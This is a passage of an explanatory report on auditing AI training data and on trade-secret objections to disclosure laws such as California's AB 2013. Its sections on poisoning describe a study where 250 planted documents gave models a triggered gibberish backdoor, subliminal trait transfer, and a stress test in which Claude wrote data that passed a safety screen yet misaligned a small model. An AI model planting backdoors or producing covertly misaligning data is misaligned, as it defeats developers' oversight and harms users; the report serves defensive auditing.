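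The filtered models did much worse on the biology questions and about as well as before on unrelated subjects. They still lacked the knowledge after further training on about 300 million tokens of the relevant science, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. But they could use the information if someone put it in the prompt, and none of the defences the researchers tried withstood further training combined with such prompts. Filtering seems to work better for precise facts than for tendencies such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from many kinds of text.

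Several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful material from their pretraining data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they had removed, how much, by what method or how they knew it had worked. An auditor would need all four, plus samples of both the documents the filter kept and those it removed. As with C4, the removed documents matter because a list of terms can remove a lot of ordinary medical text along with the dangerous material.

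They should go to different people, however. Dodge and colleagues could publish the text that C4's word list had removed, since it was mostly ordinary web pages. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and code but withheld the documents they had filtered out, as a precaution. A collection of everything a safety filter caught would make it easier for someone to learn how to cause harm, so only specialists bound to secrecy should see it.

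### Test questions and illegal images

Overlap between training data and tests is easier to audit, because the auditor knows what to look for. The search of Olmo 3's data found copied puzzles that the developers' filter had missed, and older corpora had the same problem. For seven tests that require a model to write a text or complete a fact, Dodge and colleagues found between 2 and 25 per cent of the correct answers word for word in C4. They also note that GPT-3's developers found a fault in their overlap filter only after training. Retraining would have cost too much, so the developers estimated how much the overlap had affected the scores.

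To check whether test questions were in the training data, a membership query for each question is enough if the search also catches paraphrases and translations and someone independent runs it. A random sample of the data is almost useless for this. If 1,000 test questions each appeared once in Alder's 9 billion documents, a sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1 in 900 chance of containing any of them. The public needs to see only the number of matches, next to the test score.

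The same kind of search can find known illegal images. In 2023 David Thiel, a researcher at Stanford University, reported more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a dataset of more than 5 billion image-caption pairs, and LAION took it offline. Child-protection organisations keep digital fingerprints of such images, so a computer can check a whole dataset for matches without anyone looking at the pictures, which ordinary auditors usually cannot lawfully possess. The search misses images that nobody has reported.

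### Poisoned documents

Poisoned data is much harder to find because someone has tried to hide it. An attacker publishes documents, hoping that a developer will collect them and the model will learn a backdoor, which is bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that an attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team trained 72 models of four sizes, the largest more than 20 times the size of the smallest, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The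 attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up only 0.00016 per cent of the tokens in the largest model's data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. An attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. The poisoned models otherwise behaved normally, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the backdoor.

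The result means that an auditor cannot dismiss a tiny fraction of the data as harmless, but it does not show that anyone with 250 web pages can take control of a commercial chatbot. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more harmful ones may need more documents. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the full post-training that commercial models go through, and in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened it. They also did not have to get their documents past a developer's filters.

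A developer's description of its data is little help in finding poisoned documents, since the developer may not know about them. The auditor needs the data, the model and, if possible, a record of where each document came from, so that after finding a suspicious page, the auditor can check others from the same source.

### What a sample can settle

An auditor can estimate the share *p* of documents that have some feature, such as being in English, by drawing *n* documents at random. The estimate will be within 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) of the true share in about 95 per cent of such samples. For 10,000 documents, this margin is at most about one percentage point. The margin hardly depends on the size of the dataset, so a sample of 10,000 works as well for 9 billion documents as for 9 million.

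To find something rare, however, an auditor needs a sample that grows with the size of the dataset. If a dataset of *N* documents contains *k* bad ones, the chance that a random sample of *n* documents misses them all is about (1 − *k*/*N*)ⁿ. To reduce this chance to 5 per cent, the auditor needs to sample about 3*N*/*k* documents.

| Question | Random sample needed |
|---|---|
| What share of the documents is in English, to within one percentage point? | 10,000 |
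| Does one dataset have 0.7% hateful captions and another 0.6%? | 100,000 from each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference |
| What share of Alder's web pages is in Swahili, if the truth is about 0.02% and the estimate may be off by a tenth? | 1.9 million |
| Are there any bad documents, if a billion documents contain 250? | 12 million, for a 95% chance of finding at least one |
| Are there any bad documents, if Alder's 9 billion contain 250? | 108 million, for a 95% chance of finding at least one |

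A sample of 10,000 documents has a quarter of 1 per cent chance of including even one of the 250 bad documents among a billion. Reading 12 million documents at a minute each would take one person about 100 working years, so a computer would have to do it. An auditor who has a program that can recognise the bad documents may as well run it on the whole dataset.

Even if a sample contains no bad documents, the full dataset may therefore still contain many. If an auditor reads 10,000 of Alder's 9 billion documents and finds nothing wrong, the bad share is probably below 0.03 per cent, which still allows for up to 2.7 million bad documents.

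Auditors can sometimes deal with rarity by sampling within a group. If Alder has labelled its pages by language, the auditor can draw 1,000 Swahili pages and read them for quality. The labels must be accurate, because the sample would miss any Swahili pages that Alder labelled as another language. This method does not help with poisoned documents, because nobody has labelled them as poisoned.

The auditor also has to decide whether to count documents or tokens. Machine-generated text makes up 20 per cent of Alder's tokens but only 11 per cent of its documents, because those documents are longer than average. A random sample of documents would therefore understate that text's share of the training data by almost half. It would also underrepresent documents that Alder used several times, unless the auditor gives them extra weight.

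A sample of the training data can show common features, such as the main languages, the typical quality of the text or the kinds of pages a filter rejects. Finding particular items or ruling out rare ones requires a search of the full dataset.

### Harmless-looking data that changes a model

Even a full search of the training data can miss signals that shape a model's behavior. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a model a trait and had it generate unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on that data picked up the trait, even after the researchers had filtered out visible references to it. This generally happened only when the two models had started out the same or nearly the same.

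*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) describes a test in which researchers at Anthropic told Claude, the company's own model, to write training data that would pass a safety screen and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it would behave in harmful ways its developers did not intend. With enough attempts, Claude succeeded. This was a stress test on a small model, so it does not show how often such data occurs in practice.

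In both cases an auditor could have read every document and found nothing to object to. In the first case, it would have helped to know which model wrote the data, and that information belongs in a level 1b description. The models that OpenAI did not name in its summary for GPT-6 Astra could therefore matter to safety auditors as well as copyright owners.

### Whether testing the model makes disclosure unnecessary

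Some would say that auditors should test the model and not examine its training data, because harmless-looking data can produce a bad model and a developer can train a fair model on skewed data. People interact with the model and never see the data. Testing also lets the developer keep its trade secrets, and it can be rigorous. For example, the further training that O'Brien and colleagues used can reveal whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or has only learned to refuse.

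Auditors can answer many bias questions by testing a system, without seeing its training data. *Gender Shades* measured the error rates of commercial facial-analysis systems without access to their training data, and an auditor who spent months examining the training images would have learned less about those rates.

Tests can miss problems that nobody thought to test for. The health score's developer could have tested it thoroughly and passed it, because Black and White patients with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs, so the software was fair by that measure. The bias appeared only when researchers compared the patients' health. An auditor who knew that the training label was cost would have had an obvious reason to make that comparison. A backdoor is even harder to find by testing, because the tester would have to guess the trigger.

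Badly designed tests can also mislead. On the standard set of biology questions that O'Brien and colleagues started from, a model could score 46 per cent by always choosing the longest of four answers, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. The researchers had to remove or rewrite many questions to measure knowledge.

Data inspection has the same weakness as testing, because auditors mostly find what they search for. Girrbach and colleagues could count only the groups their software had labels for. But browsing data can also turn up problems that nobody had in mind, and these can suggest new tests. Dodge and colleagues did not expect to find that patents were the largest single source of text in C4, or that some of them were machine-translated from other languages.

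It therefore makes sense to test the model first when the suspected harm would show in its answers, and to ask for data when a test finds a problem the developer cannot explain. Auditors should search the training data for test questions, illegal images and poisoned documents even without a bad result, because ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal them.

### The least that each audit needs

The table uses the levels defined by Shen and colleagues. Levels 1a and 1b are descriptions of the data and its origins, 2a is a yes-or-no query, 2b is a sample, and 2c is the whole dataset. Shen and colleagues do not cover rejected documents, poisoned data or illegal images, so those entries are based on the audits above.

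| Audit question | Least sufficient level | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model treat groups differently? | No training data, only the model and a fair measure of the outcome | Anyone |
| Did the developer train the model to predict or reward the wrong thing? | 1a, including the label or the instructions to raters | The public |
| What share of the data is in each major language? | 1a, with a 2b sample to check it | The public for the figures, an auditor for the sample |
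| How well does the data cover a small group? | 2b, with a sample drawn from that group, or 2c if there are no reliable labels | Auditor |
| Whose text did a filter remove? | 2b, plus a sample of the rejected documents | Auditor, with removal rates for the public |
| How much of a model's bias comes from its data? | 2c, or a sample of many millions | Researchers under a duty of confidentiality |
| Did the developer remove dangerous knowledge? | 1a and 2b, plus rejected documents and tests of the model | Government safety specialists |
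| Which models wrote the machine-generated text? | 1b | The public |
| Are test questions in the data? | 2a, with a search that catches paraphrases | An independent tester, with the number of matches for the public |
| Does the data contain known illegal images? | 2c, searched by computer | An organisation authorised to hold the fingerprints |
| Has someone poisoned the data? | 2c and 1b, plus the model | Security specialists |

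## What disclosure can give to competitors, litigants and attackers

Alder would lose very little by publishing the share of Swahili pages that its filter removed, but publishing its users' chats could hurt many people. Other facts fall between these extremes and could help a rival build a better model, a copyright owner win a lawsuit or an attacker corrupt the next version. Developers tend to call all of these facts trade secrets, although copyright owners and attackers are not competitors.

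### xAI's case for secrecy

xAI makes the fullest public argument for secrecy in *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), which asked a federal court to block California's AB 2013. The company argues that a model's quality depends largely on data that competitors lack. For example, many developers may take court rulings from the courts' own websites, but one that also uses Justia, a less obvious legal source, may build a better legal model. If that developer had to name Justia, its rivals could start using the site at once. xAI predicted that OpenAI would almost certainly acquire any important dataset it learned xAI was using, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

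xAI makes the same argument about how much data it uses, how it balances text, images and audio, and how it cleans them. According to the law firm Goodwin, the company objects to naming any source "beyond the Internet writ large". In a later brief, Popular AI reports, xAI said that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. The company adds that consumers would gain little, because they can judge a model by how well it performs.

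The economic argument against disclosure is serious because finding good data takes many failed experiments, and a rival that reads the result does not have to pay for them. Unlike drug companies, AI developers have no data exclusivity. Rivals would certainly read what developers published. In 2024, according to the Cyprus Mail, the chief executive of Photoroom, an image-editing company, said it would be "a dream come true" to see his competitors' datasets.

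However, xAI described sources that a developer might use rather than its own. The judge who refused to block the law complained of "generalizations and hypotheticals", according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). How much a rival would gain depends on which facts the developer reveals.

### Public sources and licences

Open Future argues that the leading developers train on much the same public text, which is almost the opposite of xAI's view. Both could be partly right. A rival learns nothing from a disclosure that names Common Crawl, but it could learn a lot from one that names an obscure archive of legal briefs. Open Future's argument is also about pretraining, and the smaller datasets that developers use later are more likely to differ.

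Results from models trained on published data support Open Future's position. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a public dataset built from Common Crawl and a model trained on it with 7 billion parameters (numbers adjusted during training). The model answered 64 per cent of the questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 3 8B, a model of similar size trained on undisclosed data, scored 66 per cent but took 6.6 times as much computing to train. Meta's secret data therefore gave Llama at most a small lead on that test.

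This comparison is from 2024 and involves small models. The strongest models still come from developers that keep their data secret, but these developers also have far more computing power, so their lead does not show how much the secret data is worth.

Rivals already know about many licensed sources because the parties announce the deals. A rival that learns of an unannounced deal can approach the same publisher, unless the licence is exclusive. Prices are more sensitive. If Alder's 14 publishers could see what it paid each of them, the lowest-paid would ask for more when their contracts expired. Alder could publish only the total, so the public would know roughly how much it spends on licences but not what any one publisher accepted.

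### Mixture proportions

A good data mixture can greatly reduce the computing a developer needs. In *Olmix*, Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026) sorted training data into 64 groups and trained models with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The best tuned mixture improved results on a set of test tasks by 12 per cent over a mixture that used each group in proportion to its size, and it matched that mixture's performance in about a third as many training steps.

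A rival that copied Alder's mixture would gain much less than this, because it would already have a tuned mixture of its own and would gain only the difference between the two. When the K2 Team compared its candidate mixtures, the projected gap between the best and one alternative was about two points, which is worth having but is only part of the model's value.

Rivals can also search for a good mixture themselves. Chen and colleagues train many tiny models on different mixtures, fit a formula that predicts performance from the proportions, and choose the mixture with the best predicted result. Their method needs about three tiny models per group of data, or 195 for 64 groups. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar automated search by a commercial developer. The search method is therefore public, and a developer's secret is the mixture it found.

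The best data mixture for one developer may not work for anyone else. In *Repetition Mismatch*, Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) mixed a small high-quality dataset with ordinary web text. Longer training repeats the small dataset more often, and each repetition helps less, so the best share for a short run is too high for a long one. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters, the best share in a run about a sixteenth of the full length was 85 percentage points off the best share for the full run. Shrinking the small dataset so that the model saw it as often as in the full run reduced the error to 10 points.

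This makes percentages less useful to a rival than they look. If Alder revealed that licensed news is 1 per cent of its mixture, a rival with a smaller news archive would have to repeat its archive more often to reach the same share, and might get a worse model. To copy Alder's choice, the rival would also need to know the size of Alder's archive and how long Alder trained. A regulator that wanted to protect mixtures could therefore publish the shares and leave out the size of each source. But the method that Zhou and colleagues tested makes it cheaper for rivals to find good mixtures on their own.

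Some developers have already leaked information about their training-data mixtures by releasing their tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Developers usually build a tokenizer by repeatedly joining the pair of characters or word pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, so the order of the joins shows which pairs were common. In *Data Mixture Inference*, Hayase and colleagues (2024) compared this order with the frequency of pairs in different languages and in code, and calculated the proportions that best explained it. They estimated that 39 per cent of the data used to build GPT-4o's tokenizer was in languages other than English, and that about 60 per cent of the data used to build an early Claude tokenizer was code.

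The method recovers only broad categories, and a developer can build its tokenizer from different data than it uses to train the model. The method still weakens the case for hiding a five-line mixture like Alder's, especially if the tokenizer is public, but not the case for hiding how Alder divides its web text into dozens of finer groups.

Employees who change jobs can also take knowledge of a training-data mixture with them. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a judge dismissed xAI's suit over its former employees because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from them. Such secrets may not last anyway, but a developer could argue that secrecy matters more when it is so hard to win a case after a leak.

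### Filters

The choice of filter can matter as much as the choice of sources. Li and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters on the same web archive with different quality filters, and the models' MMLU scores ranged from 35 to 44 per cent. The best filter was a simple program that looked at words and pairs of words. Its success depended on the examples of good and bad text the researchers had carefully chosen to train it. People's judgements of quality were of little use in finding good training data, so a rival could not easily guess the right examples by reading web pages.

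A rival would therefore gain more from Alder's examples than from its code, and almost nothing from knowing that the filter discarded 85 per cent of English pages. Developers also choose how often to repeat the pages that pass. *Olmo 3* (2025) gives an example that discards the bottom 40 per cent of the data and uses the top 5 per cent seven times. Anyone can now try that schedule, and a developer can hardly claim that the general idea is a secret.

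Filters may become less valuable as computing gets cheaper. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) took a sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. Small models did better on filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best on the unfiltered sample if they trained on it for long enough. Large models seem able to ignore junk and learn a little from poor text.

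Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on an unfiltered 240-trillion-token archive could become the best choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. By the usual formula (6 × parameters × tokens), training a trillion-parameter model on as much text as Beam would take about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, or 7,000 times fewer. The researchers also extrapolate a long way from small experiments. For now, a good filter for text quality is a valuable secret. The estimate doesn't cover safety filters, which serve a different purpose.

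### Feedback, tasks and environments

Later stages of training use less data, but that data costs more per item and is easier for a rival to reuse. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) at OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and no such training. If Alder published its raters' judgements, a rival could train on them the same day without paying raters of its own.

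Disclosing training environments could also help competitors. These are simulated workplaces and problem sets in which a model attempts tasks and a program checks the results. DeepSeek (2025) raised a model's score on AIME, a mathematics contest, from 15.6 to 71 per cent by training it on problems with checkable answers. A rival that obtained a good environment would get both the tasks and the checker, which may have taken engineers months to build. Publishing the tasks would also make them useless as tests, since other developers could train on them.

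Descriptions of training data reveal far less than the data itself. Alder could say that it trained its model to repair software and that 2,300 people rated its answers without disclosing any of the tasks or ratings. The instructions to raters are somewhat more revealing, because they record what Alder has learned about making a chatbot pleasant to use. But they are also what a bias auditor needs most, and OpenAI published extracts from its instructions in the 2022 paper.

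### Why plaintiffs may worry a developer more than rivals

In March 2024, OpenAI's chief technology officer declined to say whether the company had trained its video generator on YouTube videos. Competitors would have gained almost nothing from the answer, since they already knew YouTube was a possible source of training data. But a "yes" could have led to legal trouble, because such use would breach YouTube's terms.

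*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how expensive lawsuits over training data can be. Three writers sued Anthropic in 2024, after the company had confirmed that it used the Pile, a public dataset that included a collection of pirated books. During the case they learned that Anthropic had also downloaded more than 7 million pirated copies from online libraries. In June 2025 the judge ruled that fair use, an exception in US copyright law, covered training a model on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but not building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 480,000 books.

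The name of a public dataset has almost no value to competitors, but in this case it helped start a lawsuit that cost more than most AI companies are worth. A developer's lawyers could reasonably worry more about naming public datasets on the EU form than about revealing the data mixture, which the form does not request.

Developers can reasonably argue that their fear of lawsuits deserves some protection. When they collected much of their data, nobody knew whether courts would allow training on copyrighted works. US law also lets courts award up to $150,000 per work for wilful infringement, even if the owner lost very little. For 480,000 books, the maximum would be $72 billion. A developer facing such a sum might settle even if it expected to win. Disclosure could also punish more open developers, because those that name their sources get sued while those that write only "publicly available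 data" do not.

The case against protection is stronger. Anthropic's liability came from downloading pirated books, not from disclosure. Trade secret law exists to reward companies for developing useful information, and a company does not need a reward for hiding evidence from the people whose work it copied. Under the judge's reasoning, a developer that had bought its books would have had little to fear from saying so, although other judges may take a stricter view of training. If the possible damages are disproportionate, legislators can lower them, whereas keeping the facts secret would also defeat the claims of owners who deserve to win.

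Regulators can distinguish competitive harm from legal exposure by asking a developer what a rival could do with the information. If the developer can describe only what a claimant could do with it, the objection to disclosure is about legal exposure. A full list of web addresses would pass this test because it would help rivals as well as claimants, but the name of a well-known dataset would not help a rival.

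### What attackers could learn

A source list might show an attacker where to plant text for the next model to learn. Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that they could have controlled 0.01 per cent of a large public image dataset for $60, because some of the websites on its list no longer had owners. The same share of Alder's data would be 900,000 documents, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 in their experiments.

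That weakness mainly affects people who download data from a fixed list after its publication. Dataset publishers can attach a digital fingerprint to each item so that anyone who downloads it later can tell whether it has changed. An attacker could not use the weakness to change a model that Alder had already trained. The list could help with an attack on the next model if Alder returned to the same sites, but an attacker can guess many of them without it, and a list of 3 million domains does not narrow the search much. The exact rules of Alder's filter would be more useful to an attacker, because planted text has to pass it.

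Some material is harmful in itself, such as the links to illegal images in LAION's list or the text that a safety filter removed. For such material, the developer can publish the number of documents in each category and keep the text and its location confidential.

Disclosure can also expose personal data. Page addresses can contain people's names, and a complete list would include pages that their owners have since deleted. Removing names from users' chats would not make them safe to publish. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how AOL and Netflix released supposedly anonymous records of what their customers had searched for or watched. Outsiders then identified some of the customers, and the companies could not take the data back.

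### Whether secrecy makes a model safer

Security experts distrust "security by obscurity", the claim that hiding how a system works will protect it. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military code should remain secure even if the enemy captured a description of the system. Modern ciphers follow this principle. Their designs are public, and only the key is secret.

Hall and colleagues accept that secrecy makes an attacker's work harder, but they object to relying on it. An attacker can still find a hidden flaw, and the designers may feel safer than they are. When outsiders can examine a system, they report mistakes that its makers missed. LAION's list is an example of this benefit as well as of the danger, since a researcher found the illegal images only because the list was public. A private dataset could contain the same images without anyone outside the company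 knowing.

Supporters of AB 2013 make a similar argument in the xAI case. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) quotes a court brief warning that undisclosed data can hide personal information, test questions and illegal material. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, says in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that removing certain data is probably the best safeguard against the misuse of AI for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. That is a good reason to let someone check, but an AB 2013 summary would not show how well the developer's filter had worked.

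The comparison with ciphers also fails in several ways. The owner of a stolen key can change it within minutes, but a developer whose training data has been poisoned may have to train the model again. Unlike a cipher's design, training data often contains private information, and it also shapes how the model behaves. Hall and colleagues call this an open problem.

Once people know how a developer's filter scores text, they can also write text that scores well, as websites do to rank higher in search engines. Hall and colleagues say they know of no good parallel in security, where publishing a design does not usually make it less effective. Alder therefore has a real reason not to publish its filter's exact scoring rules, even if the filter is well designed.

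Security researchers who find a flaw normally tell the company first and publish after it has had time to fix the problem. An auditor who found a way to get harmful text past Alder's filter could do the same. Hall and colleagues cite the security expert Bruce Schneier's point that open software is safer only when people study the code and developers fix the faults promptly.

Critics of obscurity are therefore right that a developer should not hide its filter from everyone, although some details should not go straight onto a website, as developers argue. A developer can show its filter to an auditor while keeping it from attackers.

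### Which items would do the most harm

The table ranks the items by how much publishing them would harm competition, safety and privacy. It leaves out lawsuits, because secrecy should not protect a developer from liability for breaking the law. The order is a judgement based on the evidence above, and the items in the middle rows differ little in harm.

| Item, most harmful first | Who could exploit it | What reduces the harm most |
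|---|---|---|
| Dangerous text that a filter removed, and links to illegal material | Attackers | Showing it only to authorised specialists |
| Users' chats and other personal data | Stalkers, fraudsters and data brokers | Showing it only to auditors, and publishing totals |
| Training environments and raters' judgements | Rivals | Describing them by type |
| Filter code, examples and scoring rules | Rivals and people trying to get text past the filter | Publishing removal rates instead |
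| Fine-grained mixture | Rivals | Delay, or merging small groups |
| Full list of web addresses | Rivals and attackers | Listing domains instead |
| Licence prices | Publishers and rivals | Publishing a total |
| List of the most-scraped domains | Attackers, and rivals to a limited extent | Waiting until the crawl ends |
| Broad mixture, and names of well-known public datasets | Almost nobody | Nothing needed |

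Delaying disclosure works best against competitors. A data mixture loses value as developers get new data and train for longer, so competitors would probably learn little from one that is two years old. Delay does much less to protect a patient whose medical history is in the data, and almost nothing to reduce the danger from instructions that would help someone make a weapon. It can also hurt copyright owners, who have three years to sue in the United States. Most courts count those years from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it, but evidence may disappear while disclosure is delayed.

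Aggregation, or publishing totals instead of individual items, protects personal data and prices if the groups are large enough. But it can also hide the people a bias auditor cares about. If Alder merged Swahili into "other languages", it would protect no valuable secret, and nobody could see that its filter had discarded 97 per cent of the Swahili pages.

Limiting who sees the disclosure reduces every harm in the table and still allows a detailed audit. The remaining risk is that the auditor's copy leaks or that an auditor later works for a rival. This risk is greatest for a short list of numbers, which a person can remember, and smallest for 9 billion documents, which are hard to take away.

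## When a law may force a trade secret into the open

A US developer can argue that a law requiring it to publish facts about its training data is unconstitutional because the law takes its property without payment or forces it to speak. xAI makes both arguments against California's AB 2013. Pesticide and tobacco companies made the property argument decades earlier, with different results.

### Secrets as property

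The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property "for public use, without just compensation". A state that wants a farmer's field for a road can take it but has to pay the farmer. An owner who wins in court may therefore get money and still lose the property.

A law can also take property by making it worthless. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the two tests that courts use. A law that wipes out all of the property's economic value counts as a taking. If some value remains, courts weigh three factors from a 1978 case about Penn Central, the company that owned New York's Grand Central Terminal. They ask how much value the owner lost, whether the law upset the reasonable expectations behind the owner's investment, and whether the government's action resembles an ordinary seizure of property.

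Few companies have used these tests to defend a trade secret. Musser expects AI developers to do so more often, because patents and copyright protect little of what makes their models good.

### Monsanto's pesticide studies

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a trade secret can be property under the Fifth Amendment. Monsanto made pesticides and had to register each one with EPA before selling it. To register them, it submitted studies of their effects on health and the environment, which had cost more than $23.6 million. A 1978 amendment to the pesticide law let EPA use those studies when it assessed rivals' products and publish much of the health and safety data. Monsanto sued to stop both.

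The Court decided that Monsanto's rights depended on what the law had said about secrecy when the company handed over each study.

| When Monsanto submitted a study | What the law said | Could Monsanto claim a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing specific about the secrecy of pesticide data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | EPA could not publish trade secrets that the company had marked, or use them for a rival without its consent | Yes |
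| From 1 October 1978 | EPA could publish health and safety data, and could use a company's data for rivals within set limits | No |

For the earliest studies, Monsanto cited the Trade Secrets Act, which forbids officials to leak secrets. The Court replied that the act was not a promise to Monsanto, and that a company in a heavily regulated industry should have known the government might disclose its data. Justice O'Connor disagreed on this point and thought the act had given Monsanto good reason to expect secrecy.

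Between 1972 and 1978, Congress promised secrecy, and Monsanto invested and submitted studies on that basis. If EPA later broke the promise, it could owe Monsanto money. After 1978, Monsanto knew the terms in advance. It could accept them in return for permission to sell, or keep its studies secret and not sell the product in the United States.

Even for the middle period, the Court did not block the law. Monsanto first had to seek payment from the rivals that relied on its studies, through arbitration if they could not agree, and could then sue the federal government for any shortfall. The Court also accepted that helping rivals enter the market sooner was a legitimate public purpose.

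In a footnote that is important for bias and safety audits, the Court explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors. If a disclosure shows that a product is harmful and customers stop buying it, the company has lost sales but not a trade secret. If Alder, the invented developer, had to publish the share of Swahili pages that its filter removed, it could not claim compensation for losing Swahili speakers as customers. It might have a claim if it had to name an obscure archive it had trained on and a rival then copied the choice.

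### Cigarette additives in Massachusetts

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand, in descending order of weight. The state could publish the lists if health officials found that publication could reduce risks to public health. Federal law already required companies to report their ingredients, but not by brand, and officials had to keep those lists confidential. The Massachusetts lists would have resembled those on food packets, except that a company could not have listed its flavourings only as "natural flavors".

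The federal appeals court in Boston struck down the requirement in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002). As Musser explains, the two judges in the majority disagreed about why. Judge Selya thought that publication destroys a trade secret completely and is therefore always a taking. Judge Torruella applied the *Penn Central* factors and reached the same result. He wrote that a state that wants to destroy valuable secrets should have to show "more than a possible beneficial effect".

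The tobacco companies won where Monsanto had mostly lost, partly because they got nothing in return for their secrets. Monsanto received permission to sell a new pesticide, but the tobacco companies had been selling cigarettes in Massachusetts for generations, and Torruella did not accept that continuing to sell them meant agreeing to give up the recipes. Massachusetts also had no procedure for paying the companies, whereas Monsanto could go to arbitration. The state wanted the recipe for each brand, while Monsanto's dispute was mostly about studies of what its products did.

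A law that requires ingredient lists can still be constitutional after *Reilly*. In 1919 the Supreme Court let Kansas require a syrup maker to print the percentage of each ingredient on the label, and *Monsanto* cited that decision with approval. *Reilly* binds only federal courts in New England and Puerto Rico. But Musser notes that it is the only case in which a court has invalidated an entire statute for taking trade secrets, so companies that challenge disclosure laws rely on it heavily.

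### When the government can make a company speak

The First Amendment protects the freedom not to speak, including a company's freedom not to state facts about itself. How much protection the company gets depends on what the law makes it say.

| Test | When courts use it | What the government must show | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | The company must state uncontroversial facts about its own product or service | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and is not unduly burdensome | Warnings about a lawyer's fees |
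| Intermediate | The law restricts commercial speech, or requires a commercial disclosure that does not qualify for the lenient test | The law directly serves a substantial interest and goes no further than it needs to | Reports on drug prices |
| Strict | The law dictates the content of speech that is not commercial | The law serves a compelling interest by the narrowest means | Reports on how social media companies handle hate speech |

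The lenient test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). Philip Zauderer, a lawyer in Ohio, advertised for clients injured by a contraceptive device. He promised they would owe no legal fees if they lost, but did not mention that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to discipline him for the omission because the missing information was "purely factual and uncontroversial" and he had little constitutional interest in withholding it.

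Zauderer's advertisement was misleading, and companies have argued that the lenient test therefore covers only laws against deception. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, rejected that argument in a 2019 case about mobile-phone safety notices. The same year, it struck down San Francisco's health warnings for sugary drinks because they had to fill a fifth of each advertisement. A factual disclosure can therefore still fail if it drowns out the company's own message.

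Courts are stricter when a law makes a company take a position on a disputed subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to a California law that required social media companies to report whether and how they moderated categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The court reasoned that a company could not answer without revealing its opinions about what belonged in each category.

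### The case so far

xAI sued Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. Besides the claims about property and speech, it argued that the law was too vague for a developer to know what to publish. On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal accepted that xAI was entitled to sue but refused to suspend the law while the case continued.

On the property claim, Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026) quotes Bernal saying that dataset details could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. But according to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, xAI had offered no proof of a unique dataset, a particular size or a private process that publication would destroy. Bernal added that a company that lost a secret could sue for compensation.

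Popular AI reports that he treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which he thought the law would pass. He also found that xAI was unlikely to win its vagueness claim.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026) reports in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. In its reply to the appeal, California said that facts that help consumers choose between AI models are "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

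Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November 2026. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal will settle only whether xAI gets temporary relief. Even if xAI loses, it could go back to Bernal with a more specific complaint.

### Testing xAI's property argument

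xAI's argument has four premises:

1. The sources and sizes of its datasets, and its methods of cleaning them, are trade secrets.
2. AB 2013 requires it to publish them.
3. It reasonably expected to keep them secret.
4. California offers no compensation.

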